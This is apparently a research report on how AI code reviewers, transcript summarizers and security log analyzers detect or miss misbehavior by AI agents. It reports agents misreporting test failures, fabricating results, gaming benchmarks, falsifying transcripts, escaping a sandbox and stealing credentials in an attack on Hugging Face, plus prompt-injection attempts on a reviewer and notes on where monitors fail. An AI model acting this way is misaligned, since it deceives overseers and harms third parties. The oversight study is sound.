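A reviewer needs the author's description to know what a change is for. Without it, an intended change in behavior can look like a mistake. But when an agent wrote the code, the description is another of the agent's self-reports, and a reviewer can only partly check it without the transcript of the agent's work.

An agent can mislead a reviewer without lying. Transluce found that agents often justified skipping tests by claiming that the failures were old or unrelated to their changes, and seldom checked whether this was true. A reviewer that reads "the remaining failure is unrelated" has a reason not to investigate. One that can run the code, as OpenAI's can, can test some of these claims itself.

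Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured how strongly such assurances affect a model. They gave six models 247 files with known security flaws and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw. One version of the prompt neutrally asked the models to look for vulnerabilities, and another stated that the file was free of the specific type of flaw. The table shows results for three of the six models.

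| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral | Flawed files flagged, told secure | Fixed files flagged, neutral | Fixed files flagged, told secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 4% | 97% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 96% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 88% | 71% |

The drop in Claude Opus 4.5's detection of flawed files was not statistically significant. For the other three models, detection fell by 16 to 60 percentage points.

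The right-hand columns show that with neutral wording the models flagged nearly everything, including the fixed files, so a detection rate of 97% is weak evidence that they could tell flawed code from fixed code. The models also gave the wrong reason for many of their correct flags, from 46% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the two newer models in the table, the assurance removed more flags from fixed files than from flawed ones, so it made them less likely to flag files in general rather than specifically worse at finding flaws. That is still a problem for noticing misbehavior, because the evidence is often slight and a model that is even a little less likely to flag things may leave it out of the review.

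The researchers in this experiment put the assurance in their prompt rather than in an author's description. In a separate test on two real review tools, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that deliberately misleading descriptions could get known flaws approved, and that removing the description restored detection in every affected case. Removing descriptions permanently would deprive the reviewer of its best information about intent. A team could instead have the tool review the code without the description first and then check whether the code and description agree, though this would require a second review.

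### The hackerbot-claw case

In early 2026, an AI code reviewer publicly flagged tampering by what appears to have been an AI agent. Over about ten days, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw targeted at least seven open-source projects and ran its own code on the build systems of several. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, reports that two of the account's pull requests tried to manipulate one project's AI code reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer refused both times, put a warning at the top of each review, and recommended closing both pull requests without merging them. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

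This is a clear example of an incidental channel, but the case was fairly easy because a stranger's pull request contained written instructions to the reviewer that had nothing to do with reviewing code. An agent that quietly loosens a test for its own user gives a reviewer much less evidence. If the account's owner wanted the attacks, the agent was doing what its owner intended, so the case is better evidence that a reviewer can recognize hostile text than that it can recognize a disobedient agent.

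Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, was another target. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes two of its AI tools. One, BewAIre, is designed to detect malicious code changes, so it is closer to a purpose-built monitor than to an ordinary reviewer. It raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request appeared. The attacker's command had already run by then, but it had failed. A second attempt 18 minutes later ran successfully, but restrictions on the repository limited its effect to a harmless addition.

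The other tool used Claude to sort incoming bug reports and pass them to the right team. Claude noted that two reports contained attempts to manipulate it, ignored the attempts and went on sorting. Its remarks were in the sorting job's output, which Datadog's staff examined during their investigation. People might not look there unless they already suspected something.

### When an agent acts on the review

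AI agents increasingly read code reviews, and they may handle the comments badly. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes an experiment in which one agent wrote code, an AI tool reviewed it and another agent revised it. Imbue selected 15 tasks on which the original code already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues on eight of them, asking for more tests on six and pointing to a real or potential error on two. After the revisions, one of the 15 solutions was worse.

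The review comments were mostly reasonable, but the revising agent did harm by changing more than they asked for. In one example, the reviewer asked for more tests of a correct fix to a web browser's color handling. The revising agent, a version of Claude Sonnet, added the tests but also rewrote how numbers were rounded, and an existing test began to fail. The agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes and delivered the code anyway. A later reviewer that accepted this explanation would have missed the fault.

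More detailed reviews gave Sonnet more chances to make mistakes, since it changed 46 lines on average after a full review and 19 after a summary. Allowing it to skip anything it was not confident about eliminated the worst failures. One bad result in 15 is too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and the average score across Imbue's wider set of tasks did not change significantly. Some solutions improved because the reviewer had found a real mistake.

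Automatic revision can also hide misbehavior that a reviewer has caught. Suppose an agent deletes an inconvenient test, the reviewer objects and a second agent restores the test. The final code is correct and the objection counts as resolved, so the developer may never learn that the first agent deleted the test.

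## What summarizers and transcript analysis tools catch and miss

An agent's transcript contains much of the evidence that a code change leaves out. Summarizers and transcript analysis tools could therefore notice an agent that switched off an approval rule or invented its user's answers. But transcripts can be extremely long, and a tool that shortens them has to omit most of the text.

### How a long transcript becomes a short summary

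A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. To summarize a longer transcript, a tool commonly splits it into parts, has a model summarize each part, and has a model merge the summaries. If the merged text is still too long, the tool repeats the process.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to speed up a web page and not to touch the customer database. The run takes 800 steps, which the tool splits into 20 parts of 40 steps. At step 430, the agent deletes a table of customer records that was slowing down the page. The deletion can drop out of the summary in several ways:

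- The developer's instruction is in the first part and the deletion is in the eleventh, so the model that summarizes the eleventh part doesn't know about the rule.
- The eleventh part contains 39 other steps, mostly searches and tests. The model may cover all 40 with "found and removed the cause of the slowdown".
- If the summary of that part does mention the deletion, it is still one item in one summary out of twenty. Routine work appears in all of them, so a model that is looking for the main points may keep the routine work.
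- The wording can soften each time a model rewrites it, from "deleted the customer table" to "cleaned up the database".

The simple remedy for the first problem is to give the model the developer's instructions with every part. The other problems arise because a summary has limited space. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that most of the 6,390 transcripts in its study were between 100 and 800 messages long. A 200-word summary of an 800-message run has one word for every four messages.

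Splitting a transcript can also help. UK AISI first had a language model scan whole transcripts for particular statements, but got more reliable results when the model checked one message at a time. This works for anything visible in a single message, such as a refusal, but not for a violation hundreds of messages away from the rule it breaks, or for a required review that never took place.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. One feature it compares is whether a log records what the agent had permission to do. Without that information, a tool may report a deletion correctly but be unable to determine whether anyone had allowed it.

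### Set questions and open-ended reading

Some tools search transcripts for the answer to a set question, such as whether the agent refused its task. This gives a count that people can check, but only for behavior that somebody thought to ask about. Other tools, including ordinary summarizers, have no set question and report whatever seems important. They can catch behavior nobody expected, but two readings of the same transcript may pick out different things. If neither reading mentions a behavior, that is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

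Transluce's introduction to Docent, a transcript analysis tool, describes a behavior that nobody would have thought to search for. After failing repeatedly at a task, an agent running on GPT-4o began to write nonsense about "chestnut facts". Docent also showed that the agent kept calling software packages that were missing from its test environment. Adding them raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

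A transcript analysis tool's answer to a preset question depends heavily on the question's wording. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used a language model to count the agents that were interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Under a strict reading of the question, at least 20% of the agents qualified. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also covered some other ways of tampering with the scoring, came to around 50%.

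### Faults and cheating in evaluation logs

The most detailed evidence comes from organizations that test agents and later search the logs. Not all of these organizations were looking for misbehavior.

UK AISI's researchers checked whether their agents' scores on the hacking exercises reflected the agents' real ability. They first read a sample of failed attempts themselves, then used message counts, keyword searches and a language model to find out how common each problem was. The most serious problem was with a model they call B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted these refusals as answers, and it used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its low score was therefore weak evidence of whether it could have solved the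 exercises.

Human reading and a simple count of messages were enough to expose this fault. The language model only checked whether individual messages contained statements from a fixed list. The researchers spot-checked both its positive and negative answers, and they acknowledge that a statistical check would have been better. The scan covered only the agents' messages, not their tool calls or hidden reasoning, so it would have missed a destructive command that an agent ran without comment. The study reports no cheating, but none of its questions was about cheating.

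Kapoor and colleagues ran their own check on benchmark scores, using Docent with GPT-5 as the judge to search 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks. Besides the agents that found answers online, the search revealed agents that made up results. In one test, agents had to reproduce the findings of published research by running the original code. When the code failed, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 edited a file to insert invented values.

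In two of the published examples, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 came across a benchmark answer but did not use it. A summary that reported only that the agent had "found the benchmark's answers online" would make a well-behaved agent look as if it had cheated.

The most consequential problem revealed by Docent was a data leak in TAU-bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can handle customer service requests. The benchmark's official software includes a ready-made agent that receives a few worked examples. Some of those examples came from the test itself, which made the agent's scores meaningless. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 running this agent, and they believe they would not have noticed the leak from the scores alone. They excluded its scores from their results. The published examples of unsafe bookings and payments came from the same agent.

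People checked 116 runs that Docent had flagged under three of the questions. Between 87% and 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the question. But these questions were about following instructions and double-checking results, so the figures don't measure how reliable the cheating flags were. The team also did not measure recall, because looking for missed cases in such long transcripts is much harder.

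The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool specifically to search for cheating in logs it had collected for other purposes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that several language models received each transcript, along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. The list ended with an "other" category, which gave the models some room to flag cheating of kinds not listed. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then reviewed every case in which cheating appeared to have succeeded.

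There were few such cases on most of the benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-5 three times solved an exercise by finding a solution online, and o3 did so once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench, o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault, in one case by disabling the failing check. On another benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular security flaw to make a server unresponsive, but instead overwhelmed it with random data. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench exercise, and none succeeded. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed other cases.

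Some of this was arguably not misbehavior. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the original instructions for Cybench did not forbid agents from looking up solutions, so an agent could spoil the measurement without clearly disobeying its instructions. When CAISI made its rules more explicit, its tool also raised fewer false alarms.

The reviewing models needed a lot of help. They had trouble telling from the transcript whether an agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the result. On hacking exercises, they often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating until they received the intended solutions. They also did best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore. A summarizer of everyday work usually has none of this help, and most everyday tasks have no official solution. These studies show that logs can contain a lot of evidence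 of misbehavior, but are weak evidence that a summarizer would mention it unprompted.

### How Hodoscope finds unusual behavior

Hodoscope, the system that Zhong and colleagues built to find new kinds of misbehavior, uses summaries to sort an agent's actions rather than to replace the record. It works as follows:

1. It splits each transcript into individual actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result.
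2. A language model condenses each action into two lines of about ten words each. The first describes what the agent did and the second gives a likely reason. The model leaves out the names of files and projects, so similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
3. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, which Hodoscope uses to place similar actions close together on a two-dimensional map.
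4. Hodoscope compares groups of runs, such as those of different AI models, and highlights the areas of the map where one group has unusually many actions.
5. A person opens some of the highlighted actions, reads the originals and decides whether anything is wrong.

The highlighting in step 4 depends on a simple difference, calculated at each point on the map:

difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

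A high value means only that the behavior is distinctive. One model may just tend to look for bugs differently, so a person using Hodoscope judges whether the behavior is a problem.

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three benchmarks. Their new discovery was on Commit0, where MiniMax-M2.5 had copied code from the project history. Four other models' scores also fell by 12 to 13 percentage points after the benchmark's maintainers removed the history. On ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating, Hodoscope separated several methods of cheating, such as changing the tests and adding code that worked only for the tested cases. On SWE-bench, it helped the researchers rediscover the trick of copying fixes from the history, although only 79 of the suspect model's 4,006 actions involved the relevant command. In each case, the researchers needed less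 than ten minutes and looked at no more than 12 actions.

They also measured how many actions a person would have to check, in the order Hodoscope suggests, before reaching a clear case of misbehavior. The table shows averages over ten trials.

| Benchmark | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without the summaries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

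Without the summaries, Hodoscope did no better than a random order on SWE-bench. The summaries helped by leaving out details such as project names and file paths, which fill the raw actions and would otherwise determine which ones count as similar. Losing these details does little harm because the reviewer can click to open the original action. But someone who receives a summary by email may never look at the transcript behind it.

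Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and it loses much of its advantage if misbehavior is equally common in every group. It may also miss something that happens in only one run, because a single action does not form a visible cluster. It is therefore better at exposing repeated misbehavior, such as copying answers, than a single disastrous act, such as deleting a customer database. A tool that reads each run separately has a better chance of catching the single act.

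Once people discover a type of misbehavior with Hodoscope, they can instruct a monitor to check for it. But when Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a monitor's instructions, the results improved with two weaker models and got worse with the strongest model tested. They suggest that the examples may have caused it to overlook other kinds of cheating.

### Reading the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack

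METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how AI tools perform on a large and confusing real case. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had exchanged on an unauthorized message board.

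The researchers gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed several layers of subagents. At first, the model's safety filters for hacking interfered with the work, so OpenAI had to provide a version without them. A company that runs a standard summarizer on a transcript full of hacking might have the same problem and no way around it.

The investigation used roughly $400,000 in OpenAI model credits, which the company provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went to analyzing the message board. UK AISI spent about £30 to answer one set question about each of 90 much shorter transcripts, or about 33 pence per transcript. Few companies would pay hundreds of dollars to summarize a single run.

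The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Much of this was hard to follow, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers tried to spot-check it, but short excerpts from the transcripts and messages made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to take much of the analysis on trust. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was actually an agent's name.

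One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart for an early draft, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers did not notice the missing data for some time, and they expect that other errors remain. Another analysis agent described how a group of agents had pressed one of its members to sabotage its own task for an experiment. The write-up indicated that the agent had decided to go ahead, but did not make clear whether the analysis agent had confirmed that the sabotage took place.

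The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Some of the attacking agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. An automated search found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several others, including one from the agent that had started the message board. All the falsified entries METR found were small and obvious tests, and METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. A summarizer that treats the transcript as a true record would repeat a successful falsification as fact.

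More generally, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request containing malicious changes to a private Hugging Face project, and gave it an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account of this episode did not clearly explain that this conduct was malicious and deceptive, which METR says made the account "substantially misleading".

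The researchers then had a second analysis agent review the episode. It suggested that the first one might have made the behavior sound too concerning. It argued that the other agents on the message board had given the attacking agent approval, and that the project's owner might have too, for all the attacking agent knew. But the other agents had no authority to approve anything, and the credentials were stolen. The second analysis agent made the account worse by relying on the same excuses.

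A likely reason is that an agent's transcript consists largely of its own reasoning and descriptions of what it is doing. A tool that summarizes the transcript faithfully will tend to preserve the agent's justifications, much as reading an agent's reasoning can lead a monitor to accept it. The analysis agents in this case were investigating a known attack. A summarizer preparing a routine progress update would probably be even less likely to call the pull request malicious.

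METR saw no sign that either analysis agent had deliberately misrepresented the episode, but its methods could not rule this out. GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of investigator, because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR warns that the anecdotes in its report may make the agents' motives look better, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were.

The findings that METR could check against independent evidence are more reliable. For example, to test whether its collection of transcripts was complete, the team picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the action that had posted it. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 tool calls, which the team used to test its reconstructed timeline. By contrast, the analysis agents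 reported that 97 of 100 agents had joined the attack at least partly to learn about or access the system that would score their work, but the researchers did not have time to check those classifications carefully.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. Giving the agents better instructions also reduced the errors somewhat. But METR says an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 50 hours for each one. Reading all 1,300 would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

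## What log analyzers caught in the attack on Hugging Face

METR's investigators studied the attack on Hugging Face weeks after it ended, using the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face had to notice the attack while it was happening. Its AI log analyzer had access only to the traces that the agents' actions left on the company's systems, not to the agents' instructions or reasoning.

### How language models sort security alerts

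A company's servers, networks and cloud accounts record events such as logins, commands and connections. Detection software compares these records with rules or normal patterns and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Most alerts turn out to have harmless causes, such as an employee logging in from a hotel or a developer's new script reading more files than usual.

An analyst can fully investigate perhaps 20 to 30 alerts in a shift, according to Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach*, a security vendor's article on the incident. If a team of four receives 5,000 alerts a day, it can investigate about 100 of them, so software has to set aside the other 98%. Security staff call this sorting triage, and some companies now give part of it to language models. A typical system works in stages:

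1. It scores each alert. The model receives the alert with some context, such as what the account usually does, and estimates how likely an attack is and how serious it would be.
2. It links related alerts. The system groups alerts that involve the same account, machine or network address, and the model judges whether they make sense as steps in a single attack.
3. It passes a few groups on. Most go into storage, some join a queue for the next working day, and the most serious should page a responder immediately.

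Older software can also link alerts, mainly by matching fields such as account names. A language model can read the commands and error messages themselves, even when different tools format them differently, and explain in a sentence why a group of alerts looks like an attack.

Linking is important because a single sign of an intrusion is usually weak. Suppose that one hour in 10,000 on a particular server includes an intrusion, and that each of several kinds of odd event is ten times as likely in such an hour as in a normal one. Each event then multiplies the odds of an intrusion by ten:

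odds of an intrusion after n odd events = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 10ⁿ

| Odd events in the same hour | Chance of an intrusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 91% |

A tool that scores each event separately produces five alerts with a 0.1% chance each, none of which justifies waking anybody. The calculation assumes that the events are independent in a normal hour, but often they aren't. One faulty script can cause all five, and a good analyzer has to recognize such innocent explanations too.

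The first evidence of the attack on Hugging Face was of the kind in the top row. SANS, a security training organization, notes that the agents' early reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation.

### From intrusion to disclosure

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. They ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). For the first two days, the agents mostly worked outside Hugging Face's systems. They escaped from OpenAI's test environment, set up a base on another company's service and looked for ways into Hugging Face.

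According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, and first ran a command on one at 16:07 the same day. A daily count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts 44% of the recorded actions on that Saturday and 22% on Sunday.

Hugging Face's triage system used language models to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data, and the company says it detected the compromise by correlating those signals. In its disclosure of Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face says only that it detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". According to noze, the agents' last recorded action came after the security team had cut their network access, so the response was under way by Monday, July 13.

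By then the agents had been active on production systems for more than two days. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one server to administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). A responder who investigated on Saturday evening could have prevented much of this, but by Sunday morning it was largely too late.

Accounts differ on what went wrong. According to TryHackMe, a cybersecurity training site, the system linked signals from several layers of Hugging Face's defenses into a picture of an attack, but it did not raise the alert's criticality or trigger the on-call team, which delayed the response. According to noze, the signals were never linked during the attack. TryHackMe's version fits better with Hugging Face's statement that linked signals exposed the intrusion, and both accounts agree that the alert's rating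 was too low. The tool therefore detected the attack and reported it, but not with enough urgency.

After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The mention of "any day" suggests that the weekend had contributed to the delay. But faster paging helps only if the system rates the alert as severe, which it failed to do in this attack. Hugging Face could lower the threshold, but false alarms would then reach people at night. A company that gets 5,000 alerts a day and wrongly rates one in a thousand as severe will page somebody unnecessarily five times a day.

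### Identifying the agents

Hugging Face recognized within days that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but it didn't know whose. The agents were running on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws. Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure suggested that the attacker might be using a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Alibaba's team also had trouble identifying the source when its firewall flagged a server, and first suspected an outside break-in.

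The warning could help Hugging Face's staff shut the agents out of the company's systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and it did not know that they had broken into another company. On July 17, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack to OpenAI on July 20, a week after it ended. OpenAI's staff were investigating a different alert when they found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singles this out as how OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned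 up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held only part of the evidence, so no log analyzer working from one company's records could have made the connection.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21. Hugging Face published its detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and OpenAI published its full report on August 26.

It was also hard to tell from the outside how many agents were involved and what they wanted. In its timeline, Hugging Face describes "the agent" in the singular and infers that it wanted to steal the solutions to its test. METR, which had the transcripts, estimated that about 700 agents took part and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's conclusion about their motives relies partly on analysis agents that made mistakes, but it also draws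 on the attacking agents' own reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have during the attack. Developers need to know the motive to prevent another intrusion, even though responders can stop one without it.

### How far the success generalizes

The attack is the largest known case in which an AI log analyzer brought misbehavior by AI agents to light, but one case is not enough to estimate the analyzer's recall. The total of 17,600 actions can't serve as the denominator, because many of those actions never touched a system that the analyzer covered. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs that it recovered from the agents' outside base and matched with its own records.

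The agents' activity was also noisy. Most of their actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), and security tools look for failed attempts to get into a system. An agent that misuses access it already has produces far fewer such failures.

In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI run found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed on the internet. The agents used the tokens to create a repository and set up a small web proxy (a program that passes on requests to other sites). In a log, this misuse looks much like legitimate use, because the tokens are valid and both actions are allowed. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents broke into four accounts on four services, and that OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners. This suggests, but does not prove, that at least some of the owners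 had not noticed.

Every destructive request the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud services was a dry run, in which the service checks whether a request would work without carrying it out. A tool that detects only damage would miss these requests, but a log analyzer has a better chance of catching them because they can leave a record.

The agents encoded much of their traffic and sent it through well-known public services, which do not trigger alerts for suspicious addresses. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic. A language model that reads encoded text without decoding it might notice something odd without identifying what the agent has taken.

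Other evidence was readable but misleading. SANS notes that Hugging Face's responders had to work through events full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled rootkits, malicious software that hides an intruder's presence. The agents apparently did not mean to confuse anyone, but an analyzer that treated every such fragment as evidence of an attack would have reported attacks that never happened. Responders might then have wasted hours on them while the real theft continued.

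### Earlier signals at OpenAI

OpenAI had reason to be concerned weeks before the attack. Its agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other and from the internet, but they shared a service called Artifactory that supplied them with software packages. On May 12, one agent used Artifactory to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and they gradually came to use the service as a message board. The table compares the signals that reached people at OpenAI with those that reached people at Hugging Face.

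| Date and company | Tool or source | Intended purpose | What it showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26, OpenAI | An internal team (no tool named) | Not stated | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| June 27, OpenAI | Cybersecurity monitoring tool | Detect attacks on company systems | A port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to find services that respond | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
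| July 4–5, OpenAI | An outage of Artifactory, then an alert from monitoring systems | Not specified | On investigation, an unauthorized account and administrator-level control of Artifactory | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 11–13, Hugging Face | AI triage of security alerts | Find intruders | Linked signs of an intrusion | Cut the agents' access and replaced stolen credentials |
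| July 19, OpenAI | Cybersecurity monitoring tool | Detect attacks on company systems | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Investigated, and began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |

OpenAI does not describe any of its tools in the table as AI-based, so they are not incidental channels as defined here. They are still useful evidence because an AI log analyzer at OpenAI would have worked from the same signals.

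On June 27, the warning was accurate, and responders worked out that agents in a hacking evaluation were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call still advised that the run could continue, two weeks before the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers. A better analyzer could have added little, because the staff already had the main facts. Why people let such warnings pass is a separate problem from detection. In this case, a port sweep may have looked like part of a test of hacking skills.

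The outage on July 4, a side effect of the agents' heavy use of Artifactory, led to the most thorough investigation before the attack. The responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used. It also reported a vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the public internet again. Later that day, they started new message boards in Artifactory, including the one that METR analyzed.

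According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know about the message board at that time or did not understand its significance. Yet responders had identified it eight days before the July 5 investigation, and an internal team had observed an agent using it in May. The company had not connected these three pieces of information.

This is the linking problem again, spread over six weeks and several teams. A log analyzer could in principle have helped by grouping the port sweep and the outage into one case, since both involved Artifactory and the same evaluation. It would have needed access to the responders' notes from June as well as the raw alerts. The analyzer might have had no record of the May observation if the team never entered it in a system the analyzer could read.

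OpenAI's chronology lists no alert from the company's own systems from July 8 to July 13, when the agents planned and carried out the attack. The company's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on July 9, but the agent then got around them. Such blocks are routine on a large network and show that a control is working. Only a tool that linked the block to the agent's next actions could have shown that the control had failed.

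OpenAI had a system built to monitor its agents' reasoning, but it had focused on internal coding rather than research runs like these. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Security tools were the main remaining channel, and their warnings went to security responders, who may not have known what the evaluation was supposed to allow.

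The alert on July 19 finally led to the discovery, somewhat by luck. It concerned agents' actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials only because they investigated this separate problem. If those other agents had not misbehaved, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what had happened, although Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

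Even on July 19, responders were slower than the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a central store, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The agents had come close to being able to interfere with the tool, but OpenAI does not report that they used these credentials to do so.

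### When a model refuses to read the evidence

After the intrusion, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyze the attackers' action log. It first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. The analysis required submitting large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Hugging Face says the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work.

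Such safeguards exist because an intruder could also ask a model to explain captured code or decode stolen credentials, and could easily claim to be investigating an attack. The provider can usually judge only by the text of the request. In this case, the defenders had to work with full safeguards even though the agents attacking them had been running with reduced ones.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company. Hugging Face's staff used the model to decode most of the hidden traffic and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

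These refusals, like the filters METR's researchers ran into, affected the investigation of a known attack. Hugging Face does not report that its triage system refused anything while detecting the intrusion. One possible reason is that triage works mostly with short alerts, while the later analysis involved complete commands and malicious code. An analyzer that reads more of the original evidence is more likely to set off a safeguard.

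Refusals could be a serious weakness in an incidental channel, because they are most likely in the worst cases, unless somebody has set up the system to treat them as alarms. Suppose a log analyzer reads 1,000 groups of alerts, of which four are real attacks, and the model refuses to process five groups, including three of the attacks. If the software records a refusal as "no finding", the tool can catch at most one of the four attacks, even though it processed 99.5% of the groups. If the software instead sends every refusal to a person, that person has five extra groups to check and finds an attack in three of them.

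A newer model may also be worse for this work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media (*Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*) that he still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards in newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. This is one practitioner's experience, but it means a company could upgrade the model behind its log analyzer, see better results on everyday alerts, and learn only during an attack that the new model's safeguards block it from analyzing the evidence.

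OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable models for security work through special access programs, which may reduce the problem for professional defenders. A company that uses a general-purpose model to summarize server logs is less likely to have joined one. It could test for refusals in advance by running the tool on records of an old attack, preferably with the original commands left in.

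## From noticing misbehavior to getting it reported

Suppose a summarizer reads the transcript of the agent that deleted a table of customer records, and a week later nobody has done anything about it. The summarizer may not have recognized that the deletion broke a rule, or it may have recognized this but left it out of the summary. Or the summary may have mentioned the deletion, and the developer skimmed past it. Someone who sees only that nobody acted can't tell which of these failures occurred, and each needs a different remedy.

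If the summary mentions the deletion, the problem was with the reader. If it doesn't, asking the summarizer a follow-up question, such as whether the agent did anything its instructions ruled out, can help separate the other two failures. The question has to be neutral, because mentioning the customer table would give away the answer. Even a neutral question hints that there is something to find, so this test somewhat overstates what the tool originally noticed.

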